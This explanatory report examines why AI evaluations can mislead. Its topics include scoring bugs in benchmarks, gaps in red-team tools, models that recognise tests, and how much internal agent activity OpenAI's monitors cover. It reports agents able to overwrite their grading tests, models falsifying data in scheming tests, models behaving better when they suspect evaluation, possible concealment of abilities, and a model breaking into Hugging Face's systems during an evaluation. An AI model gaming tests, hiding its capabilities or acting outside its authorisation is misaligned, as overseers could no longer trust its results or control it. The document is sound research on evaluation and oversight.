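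Larger projects have the same problem. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) studied errors that developers had reported in evaluation harnesses and found that 43.3% of the algorithmic ones arose in scoring individual answers. In LM Eval, a widely used harness, the code for a test of social bias relied on the answers meaning "unknown" always being at fixed positions in a list. Their positions varied, so the harness silently misclassified more than 8,000 items. Such a mistake could raise or lower a model's score.

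This also happens with more capable models. *It's Not the Capability* (2026) ran models on coding tasks under a light harness and two stricter ones. In the stricter harnesses, 25 of the 26 failures by Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-122B were format violations, typically because the model added an explanation that the harness didn't accept. Their scores therefore understated their coding skill. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, however, regard ignoring a stated format as a genuine failure. That is reasonable if the score is meant to measure instruction-following, but not if a developer uses it to argue that the model lacks a skill.

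### Broken tasks and tools

Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of standards for testing AI agents, which are systems that use tools over many steps. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks. In seven, an agent could pass a task without the skill in question or fail it despite having the skill. In seven, the scoring method could misjudge the result. None of the ten met every standard for reporting. They also used the checklist to repair an eleventh benchmark, CVE-Bench. Several of the faults came with an estimate of their effect:

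| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Websites changed and broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | The scorer ignores wrong additions, and an AI judge accepts some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests never vary the shape or memory layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
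| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs) | An agent can overwrite the tests that grade it | Up to 100% without solving anything |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | The scorer looks for a command in a log without checking that it ran | 32.5 points too high |

Most of these faults raised the score. An inflated score makes a product look more capable than it is on a test of useful skills, and more dangerous than it is on a test of hacking such as CVE-Bench. Overstating the danger is at least the more cautious error. Some benchmark developers now use the checklist themselves. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies it to a new test of research agents and acknowledges that the main gap is the lack of a comparison with human researchers.

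Errors that understate what a model can do are more worrying for safety. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases that evaluators found by reading the full record of what an agent did. In many agent tests, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks. In one cybersecurity test, researchers raised the score by 10% by installing missing software packages. In another, at the UK AI Security Institute, a model refused some tasks and quietly stopped working on others. The harness scored both as failures, so the test understated what the model could do. Someone who saw only the score might have concluded that the model couldn't carry out attacks that it had in fact declined to carry out.

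Kirgis and colleagues also checked τ-bench, which simulates customers talking to an airline's service agent. They found faults in 25 of its 50 airline tasks: nine had answer keys that contradicted the airline's own policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. On average, the 13 models they tested succeeded in all five attempts on 20.8% of the tasks. Without the faulty tasks, the average was 40.0%. That implies an average of about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so they were effectively impossible.

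The size of this correction may partly reflect how the researchers searched. They began with tasks that almost no model passed, so they were more likely to find faults that lower scores than faults that raise them. Still, a separate review by Amazon had flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which the researchers also flagged. AI reviewers found nearly all the faulty tasks but raised many false alarms. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33.

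The same benchmark also had a fault in the opposite direction, which could have made an agent's score too high. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that compares agents under common conditions, found that an agent supplied with τ-bench had examples from the test in its instructions. The team discovered this only after evaluating the agent, and then dropped that agent from the analysis.

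### What developers have corrected

Some of the best evidence comes from organisations that corrected their own published results. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Its developers first reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42%. Their December 2025 correction, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, reports that the score rose to 78% when the model used Anthropic's own agent software, and to 95% after they fixed the grading.

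The developers ran each paper's code three times and calculated an acceptable range for the answers to allow for small variations. When all three runs gave the same number, the range contained only that number, and the scorer rejected answers that differed only by a rounding error. Other tasks allowed more than one valid reading, but the scorer accepted only one. Altogether, it marked correct answers wrong on eight tasks. A ninth task was impossible because the data was no longer online.

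Nobody had noticed the grading errors while the best agents scored around 20%, since most failures were real. A stronger agent solved more tasks, sometimes by valid methods the developers hadn't anticipated, so the scorer made more mistakes in grading it. An outside researcher, Nicholas Carlini, reported the errors, and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page now carries a notice about them.

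METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, has corrected its results both upward and downward. It publishes "time horizons" for AI models. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. Kirgis and colleagues list a scoring bug in one of METR's task collections that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a wider overhaul that removed 15 tasks and changed 53, some of them because the scoring code had errors. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the one for an early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. But METR added 73 tasks at the same time, so we can't tell from these changes how much the scoring errors mattered.

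A later mistake was in the statistics. Fixing it lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). Older models' figures changed less, so the mistake had also made progress look faster than it was.

METR's treatment of breakdowns is closer to what Evron recommends. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation of about 1,000 runs should take a day but usually takes at least one to two weeks. The infrastructure often breaks or a task needs fixing, and METR then restarts the runs. People also review runs that look like cheating before the results go into the analysis.

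A benchmark that replaces a faulty one may be faulty too. OpenAI found serious faults in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are also broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests reject correct code because it differs from the original code in details the instructions didn't mention, which makes scores too low. Others barely check the requested feature, which makes scores too high.

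The best models had reached 80.3% on this benchmark. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The true share of broken tasks could be higher than OpenAI's estimate, because its reviewers closely examined only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. OpenAI acknowledges that such flaws can distort safety cases, since it uses evaluation results when deciding whether to release models.

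### When nothing happens and the harness records a pass

About 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks have no legitimate solution. For example, a customer may want to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. For these tasks, the harness checks whether the booking database is unchanged at the end. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent that returns nothing passes all of them. Its overall score of 38% is higher than the 35% of an agent built on GPT-4o. An agent that crashed or ran out of time would get the same credit. This error rewards an agent that does nothing, while the faults that Kirgis and colleagues found penalise an agent that follows the policy, so they don't cancel out.

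Safety tests are especially prone to this because safe behaviour often means not doing something. *BARC-Bench* (2026) gives agents ordinary requests where the obvious approach would cross a safety boundary. A task counts as safe if none of five attempts contains a violation, even if the agent defers instead of finishing. This is deliberate, because the benchmark is mainly meant to measure how often agents do something unsafe. But the score alone doesn't show whether an agent noticed the danger or got stuck before reaching it. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests agents on aircraft emergencies, avoids this confusion by classifying each run as successful, safe but incomplete, or unsafe.

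The choice of denominator can also hide failures. In *ShellBench* (2026), 17.1% of 84,600 attempts at everyday tasks failed at least one safety criterion. The total includes attempts at tasks with no safety criteria, so the rate is lower than it would be among tasks that do test safety. However, some of the failures are only omissions. In one group of tasks, 646 of 846 attempts failed a criterion that required the agent's plan to account for a school pickup, though no child was left waiting.

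Several recent benchmarks remove broken runs from the score. *HarnessRisk* (2026) excludes empty replies, service outages, abnormal exits and verdicts the scorer cannot read, so that an outage doesn't look like a safe refusal or a failed task. *AgentBoundary* (2026) makes similar exclusions and publishes them as a separate coverage figure. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) reports an "indeterminate" rate for runs left inconclusive by a tool failure or interruption. Zhu and colleagues would go further and stop the evaluation when an outside service fails, so that the person running it finds out.

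Excluding broken runs is better than counting them as safe, but it can still skew comparisons between models. In *DAR* (2026), a study of agents that reason about legal and company rules, 12.1% of trials with open-source models ended in an error, compared with 0.7% with closed models. Most of the errors were timeouts. If a safety test had the same pattern, excluding the errors would mean scoring the two groups of models on different sets of completed tasks.

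Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at tasks that could lead it to do harm. It does harm in 45, behaves safely in 855 and times out in 100. Counting the timeouts as safe gives a harm rate of 4.5%, and excluding them gives 5%. If all 100 timed-out attempts would have ended in harm, the rate would be 14.5%. The timeouts probably fall on the longest tasks, and if those are also the riskiest, 5% is too low. A reader who doesn't know about the timeouts can't work out this range.

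A harness that discards every crashed run can lose cases in which the agent did harm before the crash. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that an agent can earn credit for a task even though its run ended abnormally. An agent could likewise delete a customer's files and then crash.

Recording every failure as "unsafe" doesn't help either. In the R-Judge benchmark, models read 571 records of agents' behaviour and decide whether each is safe. The benchmark labels 52.7% of them unsafe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) calculated the score of a model that always answers "unsafe". Its F1, a common score that combines precision and recall, would be 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of unsafe records. That comes to 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models in the comparison. So a broken monitor that gave only unreadable replies would outrank five working ones if its harness recorded those replies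 as "unsafe". Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the safe and the unsafe records, would be 0.5, no better than guessing.

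## What do red-team tools and capability tests leave out?

Even if a developer fixes every fault of this kind, the result accurately describes only how one version of a model behaved on one set of inputs. It may still be poor evidence about harms that nobody thought to test, skills that the tasks didn't bring out, or how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

### Harms that nobody listed

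Every red-team tool has a threat model built into it, whether or not its makers wrote one down. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that surveyed 23 red-teaming tools and related resources, uses the example of a bank that hires people to break into its vault. The bank gives them lockpicks and rope if it is worried about burglars, or personnel files if it is worried about con artists. If the team with the lockpicks fails, the bank still doesn't know whether a con artist could persuade an employee to open the vault.

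According to CSET, garak's threat model centres on attackers who use unusual formatting to make a model ignore its earlier instructions. A garak run that finds no problems is therefore little evidence that an office assistant won't destroy company files on its own while working for an honest user. Harnesses such as Inspect let testers supply their own cases, but a team that can't code may be limited to the threat models that came with the tool.

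Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, sorted 210 safety benchmarks by how well people already knew and understood the risks in them:

| Kind of risk | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known and understood | A fixed list of jailbreak prompts | 170 (81%) |
| Expected but not yet understood | An automated search for new jailbreaks | 33 (16%) |
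| Documented, but rarely treated as a safety risk | Inputs unlike the training data | 5 (2%) |
| Unforeseen | AI agents that copy one another's behaviour | 2 (1%) |

The last row is less serious than it looks, because nobody can write a fixed test for a harm nobody has imagined, and a harm that a benchmark uncovers soon counts as known. It is more worrying that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) state which risks they leave out. Someone who runs ten of the others and finds no problems has no list of what remains untested.

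Several recent studies found that automated attackers discover more vulnerabilities than human testers do, faster and at lower cost. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, accepts this but argues that it holds only within a fixed set of harms. A program can search that set more thoroughly than people can, but it cannot detect that a harm is missing from the set.

His main precedent is cryptography, where academics judged systems by their mathematics for about two decades. In 1993, Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud and found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation, mistakes in deployment and the abuse of human procedures. In a more recent case from medicine, manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen, mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen in Black patients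 nearly three times as often as in white patients.

Gaikwad also ran a small experiment with 100 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. He used a translation model to translate them into five other languages, then sent all the versions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. A second AI model labelled the replies safe or unsafe. He then dropped the 25 requests for copyrighted text, because the model could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones, so those requests measured skill instead of safety. The table converts his percentages into counts. "Contextual" requests come with background text.

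| Language | Unsafe, of 50 standard requests | Unsafe, of 25 contextual requests | Total of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Altogether, the model gave unsafe replies to 35 of 375 requests in other languages (9.3%) and to none of the 75 in English. Gaikwad calculates that a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 770 experiments. That calculation treats the 375 requests as independent, although they are the same 75 requests in five languages. But the result doesn't depend on pooling them. In Tagalog, the weakest case, five requests produced unsafe replies in translation but not in English. If the language made no difference, the chance that all five unsafe replies would be in Tagalog is 1 in 32. For Swahili and Bengali, the equivalent chance is 1 in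 256.

The difference is therefore probably real, but its cause is unclear. No speaker of these languages checked the labels. If the scorer wrongly flags harmless Yoruba more often than harmless English, scoring errors explain part of the gap. Gaikwad says that his experiment can't separate scoring errors from translation errors, limited training data or cultural framing. To check the translations, he kept only those on which two translators roughly agreed, and the rates changed by at most 2.4 percentage points.

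The experiment supports Gaikwad's claim that English tests miss failures in other languages, but it gives much weaker support to his claim about automation. All the harms were already on HarmBench's list, and an entirely automated process found them in about two hours on a laptop. A person had to decide to add the languages, which is Gaikwad's point, but nobody needed local knowledge after that. A direct test would compare an automated attacker using an English-centred list of harms with evaluators native to other places, and count the locally specific harms each found. Gaikwad says the result of such a test could refute him, but he hasn't run one.

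Automation can sometimes find harms outside the original list. According to Yu and colleagues, one team had language models write the test questions and discovered failures that nobody had anticipated, and another let several AI agents interact and found herding. But these are only two benchmarks out of 210, so automation may seldom find such harms, or few people may have tried to use it this way.

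Developers can also add harms to the list after something goes wrong in real use, and Gaikwad thinks this has helped. In 2023, other researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time with translated prompts, compared with 9.3% in Gaikwad's study. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is loose. He expects such repairs to remain uneven because AI incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so the people who could fix a harm in Yoruba are less likely to hear about it.

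### Prompts unlike real use

A benchmark can include the right harms but use prompts that differ from what real users ask. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. She measured similarity by shared words and with a neural network that compares meaning.

| Comparison | Similarity of words | Similarity of meaning |
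|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts with one another | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark prompts with real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

By either measure, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to real queries. On two other distance measures, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the real queries. Running both therefore doesn't get a developer much closer to testing on a sample of real use.

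Kaur points out that a clean test result puts no limit on harm in real use without some assumption connecting the two. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in every conversation with a confused elderly patient. Such conversations make up one in ten on a medical service, but only one in a thousand in the pool of prompts used to build a benchmark. A benchmark of 520 prompts would have a 59% chance of containing none of them. The developer would then report a harm rate below 0.57%, while the rate on the medical service was 10%.

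Some of the measured difference is deliberate. People seldom ask a chatbot for help with a bomb, so a benchmark that resembled ordinary traffic would consist mainly of harmless questions. Kaur's sample represents ordinary use, but real traffic also includes deliberate attacks, and a benchmark could resemble those attacks closely while differing greatly from ordinary use. She knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that could be used to check this, and she thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks. Her figures are a good reason to doubt claims about everyday safety that rest on AdvBench, but they are not evidence for or against its value against attackers.

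A company with records of real use can correct for part of the mismatch by weighting each failure rate by how often users make that kind of request. Yu and colleagues did a similar calculation and found that systems with similar benchmark scores differed about tenfold in implied risk. The correction works only for kinds of request that the benchmark includes.

### Why a failed task sets no ceiling

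Capability tests measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as exploiting a flaw in software. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that these tests give a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper bound. A success shows that the model has the skill, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't find the prompt, tools or extra training that would have brought it out.

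On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw. Another project, Naptime, then gave the model better software for the task without changing its weights. It exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. Treating the original 5% as the model's limit would have underestimated its ability by a factor of at least 14.

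How much a missed skill matters depends on the threat. For misuse by people, testers only need to be better than the attackers at bringing out dangerous skills. They can have real advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training, but they lose those advantages if the weights leak or the developer publishes them. If the worry is a model that acts on its own, testers need to do more than beat human attackers, because the model might use abilities that no human managed to bring out. Further training can reveal some hidden skills, but it requires examples of the skill, and nobody has examples of a kind of attack that humans haven't invented.

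A failed capability test, like a red-team campaign that finds nothing, can be strong evidence on its own that a model lacks a skill if the procedure nearly always brings out that skill in models known to have it. Barnett and Thiergart go too far in denying this about failed tests. The inference still assumes that the new model resembles the models known to have the skill, and that assumption gets harder to defend as models become more capable or have reasons to hide what they can do.

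Tests can also fail to give an upper bound on a model's capabilities because the model does too well on them. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release on 38 of its hardest software tasks, chosen to get a quick upper bound. The model generally did better than an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that every public model METR had evaluated had failed. METR reported that it could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities with these tasks and would need to develop more hard ones to do so by testing alone.

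METR still concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate R&D for frontier projects spanning multiple weeks". It based this partly on how the model failed. Mythos 5 occasionally misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks, and in a separate, more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR also drew on what it knew about earlier models and the general trend, which the new results fit. Anthropic supplied a little more information that supported this conclusion.

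The mistakes are the stronger evidence, because a model that misreads instructions is not a reliable researcher. Consistency with the trend is weaker evidence, because if the tasks were too easy to show the upper limit of the model's abilities, a model well above the trend might have produced similar results. Readers also can't examine the information from Anthropic. METR's wording allows for these weaknesses. It wrote "likely", limited the claim to full automation of long projects, and said that a more confident assessment would take more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

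Other evaluators are also running out of hard tasks. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* summarises the tests Apollo ran for companies' system cards. In October 2026, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon came close to the maximum score on Apollo's tests of the ability to sabotage AI research and exceeded the human baselines. Apollo said this made it less confident about how well the model's capabilities are bounded. A developer in that position can no longer argue that its model is unable to sabotage research, so it has to argue that the model wouldn't do so.

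### Models that recognise the test

Apollo puts models in situations where they could deceive people or sabotage their work, and counts how often they do. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes the counts hard to interpret.

The clearest case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In Apollo's tests, published in September 2026, it falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41–51% of samples, Astra's output expressed suspicion that it was being tested. Apollo had only three days with the model and could read its reasoning on two of them. It concluded that the low rates were "not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way".

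If those percentages also apply to the data-label task, at least 49% of its samples contained no mention of a test. Even if every falsification occurred in those samples, the rate among them would be at most about 0.35%. That would be reassuring if models always mentioned the tests they noticed, but Apollo doesn't assume they do. According to Forkast, a news site, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned tests of its alignment in 16% of samples, and a version of GPT-5.5 did so in 43%. Apollo warned that the lower figure might mean that Sol was less aware of being tested, or that its awareness was harder for evaluators to see.

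Gemini 4 Argon also misbehaved much less than earlier models in Apollo's tests, but a rise in stated awareness of being tested again made Apollo less confident in the improvement. When Apollo asked whether it was being evaluated, the model wrote in its reasoning, "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". In May, Apollo had found that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness of any model it had tested until then.

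Noticing a test seems to change how a model behaves. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, described experiments in which covert misbehaviour became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and less common when they added it. Low rates of misbehaviour in a model that often recognises tests therefore probably understate what it would do elsewhere. The experiments don't show how large the error would be for a later model such as Astra.

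Models can also mistake real situations for tests. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the AI evaluation company Irregular, describes models that acted in the real world while believing they were in a simulation. Irregular traced most of the problems it found to its controls on internet access. The belief didn't make these models harmless, so a developer can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that it always improves behaviour.

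In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI company. They separately measured whether the models could tell an evaluation from real deployment, and how readily they did so. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes a suite of 297 such scenarios and advises caution about the results, partly because the scenarios cover only a limited range of bad behaviour.

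### When two systems look the same to a test

A safe model and one that only behaves well in tests may produce the same report. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes this precisely using a mathematical partition, which divides replies into groups according to what an evaluator can distinguish. Replies in the same group look identical to the evaluator, whether it is a person or an AI judge.

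Let P(x) be the group into which the evaluator puts a reply x, and let B(s) and C(s) be the replies of two systems to an input s. The evaluator can't distinguish the systems if

P(B(s)) = P(C(s)) for every input s in the test.

An evaluator may be unable to tell two systems apart even when their replies differ. To distinguish them, a tester needs either a more discerning evaluator or an input that produces a difference the existing evaluator can detect. If the systems give the same reply to every possible input, no behavioural test can tell them apart.

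Mahran illustrates this with a judge that reads only the final answer to a mathematics problem. The judge sends a system one of 20 worked solutions, which combine valid or flawed reasoning with an answer from 0 to 9. The system must return a solution that looks the same to the judge. One system reads the reasoning and detects every flaw, while another ignores the reasoning. Both always return a valid solution with the same digit, so they pass all 20 cases, and the judge can't tell which one detects the flaws.

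A system that mistakes 8 for 3 will give the same reply to a solution ending in 3 and one ending in 8, and that reply must be wrong for at least one of them. Mahran proves more generally that a system can hide that it notices more than its judge, but a thorough enough test will expose it if it misses a distinction the judge makes. A pass therefore establishes only the minimum that a system can perceive. Treating every failure as a sign of concealment would wrongly flag the system that misreads 8s and miss one that is hiding its understanding.

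Adding a second judge that reads the reasoning helps only partly. A cooperative system can prove that it spots flaws by returning a flawed solution when it receives one. A system hiding this skill can keep returning valid solutions and fail in exactly the same cases as the system that ignores reasoning. Mahran concludes that a safety case based only on behaviour can't show that a model lacks an ability unless it assumes that the model is cooperating. This result is stricter than Barnett and Thiergart's because it would hold even if the testers asked in every possible way.

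The same theory gives a reason to make tests realistic. A model can behave differently in a test only if it can distinguish the test from real use. UK AISI's measurements of whether models can do this are therefore useful alongside any count of misbehaviour.

In Mahran's partitions, two inputs are either identical or distinct to a system, but an actual model may notice a difference on one occasion and miss it on the next. His proofs also show only that concealment is possible. A model would have to know how its evaluator perceives replies, be able to produce the right imitation, and have some reason to do it. His theory doesn't estimate how likely any of these conditions is.

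### Tests that come too late

Even an excellent test can't prevent an incident that happens before anyone runs the test. In 2026, an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers the reports that OpenAI and METR later published. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

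Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only that final version, shortly before its public release. Apollo gives three reasons why this isn't enough. First, a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and during that time the model could run without authorisation or tamper with its successor's training. Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and testing the model alone can't assess those. Third, the model may recognise that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness.

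Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it was already working to become an evaluator with access inside AI companies. But its point about timing is hard to dispute. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by the research organisation GovAI, likewise says that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment.

Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, writes that expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks had already suggested that leading models could carry out such an attack. That lower bound on the models' abilities was correct, but it didn't show whether or when a model would use them. The break-in happened during a cybersecurity evaluation, so testing models earlier, before they are finished, is safe only with containment that works.

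A single early test wouldn't be enough either. UK AISI describes testing throughout a model's life. Evaluators would test when a model passes the previous best results on general benchmarks, whether in training or in use, and again when the developer makes a significant change, such as connecting it to new tools. They would also retest after outside developments, such as the release of new software for running agents, because better software can make the same model far more capable, as it did in the GPT-4 Turbo example.

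*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong (annawang, 2026), suggests another approach, in which a developer would file a digital fingerprint of each new version with an auditor. For a fixed number of days afterwards, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90. Training could continue in the meantime, so the newest version would still be ahead of the tested one. The proposal allows this because a ban on further training would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

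Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out what a developer should be able to claim about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment and controls. The developer should be able to claim that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests found no tendency towards it, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that the model's reasoning is readable enough to reveal an attempt. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot with OpenAI that covers all of these stages. Red-team tools and behavioural tests mainly supply evidence for the claim about tendencies. To support the claim about internal use, a developer needs records of what the model did and a monitor that examined enough of them.

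## How much activity does a monitor see?

Developers often describe a monitor by its coverage, as in "we monitor 99% of our agents' activity". Coverage is a fraction, so its meaning depends on what the developer counted in each part. The numerator may be the activity the monitor actually reviewed, or the activity the developer meant it to review. The denominator may include every AI system in the company, or just one product, one group of models or one month.

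A monitor's coverage also depends on the unit used to measure it. Suppose an agent completes 99 short tasks and one long task that takes 100 times as much work as each short one. A monitor that skips only the long task covers 99% of the tasks but about half of the work. Both figures are correct, but the long task probably gave the agent far more opportunities to do harm than any of the short ones.

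### OpenAI's coverage figures

In March 2026, OpenAI said that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs of misalignment, in which an agent acts against the intentions of the people it works for. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of the company's most powerful models. It read everything an agent saw and did, along with the agent's written reasoning, and the more serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. The unmonitored traffic, 0.1% or less, came mostly from custom or local setups.

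In July, two outside researchers, one from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, began a three-week study inside OpenAI. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) covers the monitoring system as it existed on and before July 21 and excludes changes that OpenAI was still making. One of the study's main aims was to estimate how much agent activity the system monitored. Two news reports give the resulting figures: *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring*, by Bot Mutiny (2026), and *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring*, by Cross (2026).

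| Source and date | Activity counted | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March | Internal coding traffic | Monitored | 99.9% |
| METR, July | Internal agent traffic through the Responses API, from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 | Eligible for monitoring | About 75% to 94% |
| METR, July | The part of that traffic that came from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | Eligible for monitoring | 99.2% |

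The Responses API lets programs send requests to OpenAI's models. Agents can use it for much besides coding, so METR's wider estimate covers activity that OpenAI's March figure was not meant to include. The two figures also cover different models, since those METR counted were stronger than the one OpenAI was using as its monitor in March. OpenAI could have been right about coding in March even if a quarter of the wider traffic was outside the system in July.

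The two most comparable figures are 99.9% for coding in March and 99.2% for Codex in July. The share outside the system was 0.1% for the first and 0.8% for the second, which is eight times as large. Some of that difference may come from how the two organisations counted.

Codex also raises the combined estimate, so agents outside Codex had lower coverage than that estimate. METR didn't publish Codex's share of the traffic it counted, but if it were half, for example, between 51% and 89% of the other half would have been eligible. METR also attached "substantial uncertainty in both directions" to the combined estimate, so the true figure could be below 75% or above 94%.

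METR left some activity out of both the numerator and the denominator of its fraction. According to Bot Mutiny, METR excluded agents on OpenAI's internal research service because it couldn't determine how much traffic the service carried. If the service carried a quarter as much traffic as METR counted, and none of it was eligible, the range would fall to between 60% and 75%. When the study began, the system also didn't cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI told METR that it had monitored some of those training runs between March and June.

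These omissions matter because an agent can do harm outside ordinary office work. A figure for employees' coding traffic might not include a cybersecurity evaluation like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

### Eligible traffic and reviewed traffic

Traffic is eligible if OpenAI intended it to reach a monitor. Bugs, errors or an overloaded system could still prevent some of it from getting there. METR estimated that about 10% of the eligible Codex traffic probably went unmonitored between May and July. This estimate is rough because OpenAI hadn't logged the necessary data. OpenAI's staff found the problem before METR arrived and fixed it during the study.

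If 99.2% of Codex traffic was eligible and the monitor received 90% of that, about 89% of the total reached it. Probably about 11% of the traffic escaped review, but someone who knew only the first figure would have thought it was less than 1%. A company can therefore believe its coverage is nearly complete while a substantial part of the activity goes unread. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI's March statement was false, because METR's estimate of it begins in May.

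Outsiders can't check how METR reached these numbers. The full report is private, and OpenAI could remove anything it considered confidential or sensitive from the public version, although METR says it endorses every finding it published. The numbers are also out of date, since OpenAI has expanded the system and METR hasn't measured the new coverage.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's detection system as of the end of October. The system has four automated layers: probes that read a model's internal activations, an AI reviewer, an AI agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. People then respond. A single coverage figure for this system would be hard to interpret, because a run that only the probes checked and a run that a person read in full could both count as monitored.

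Regular publication would at least let outsiders see whether coverage is rising or falling. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three kinds of public measurement, including how well people can oversee AI agents on the company's systems and intervene in what they do. It includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own numbers, which the company plans to have outside evaluators track. But a trend means little if the activity included in the total keeps changing. A company may report a steady 99% by leaving out a new, poorly monitored product, whereas including it may lower the reported coverage even though the company is being more open.

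### Comparing the monitor with employees

A monitor that reads everything can still miss harmful behaviour. METR saw information suggesting that OpenAI's monitor had errors on less than 0.2% of requests, and found that, with a few minor exceptions, the monitor received the full record that the agents saw. These are good signs about coverage, but the error rate doesn't measure how often the monitor misses harmful behaviour. If the monitor reads a harmful run in full and classifies it as harmless, that doesn't count as an error.

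In March, OpenAI said that the monitor had flagged every problem that employees had independently reported, as well as some that they hadn't. This is a useful check, but it measures the miss rate only among problems that somebody noticed.

An invented example shows how much this can leave out. Suppose agents cause 100 problems, 40 conspicuous and 60 subtle. Employees report 20 of the conspicuous problems and none of the subtle ones. The monitor flags all 40 conspicuous problems and 15 of the subtle ones.

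| | Conspicuous | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Reported by employees | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Missed by both | 0 | 45 | 45 |

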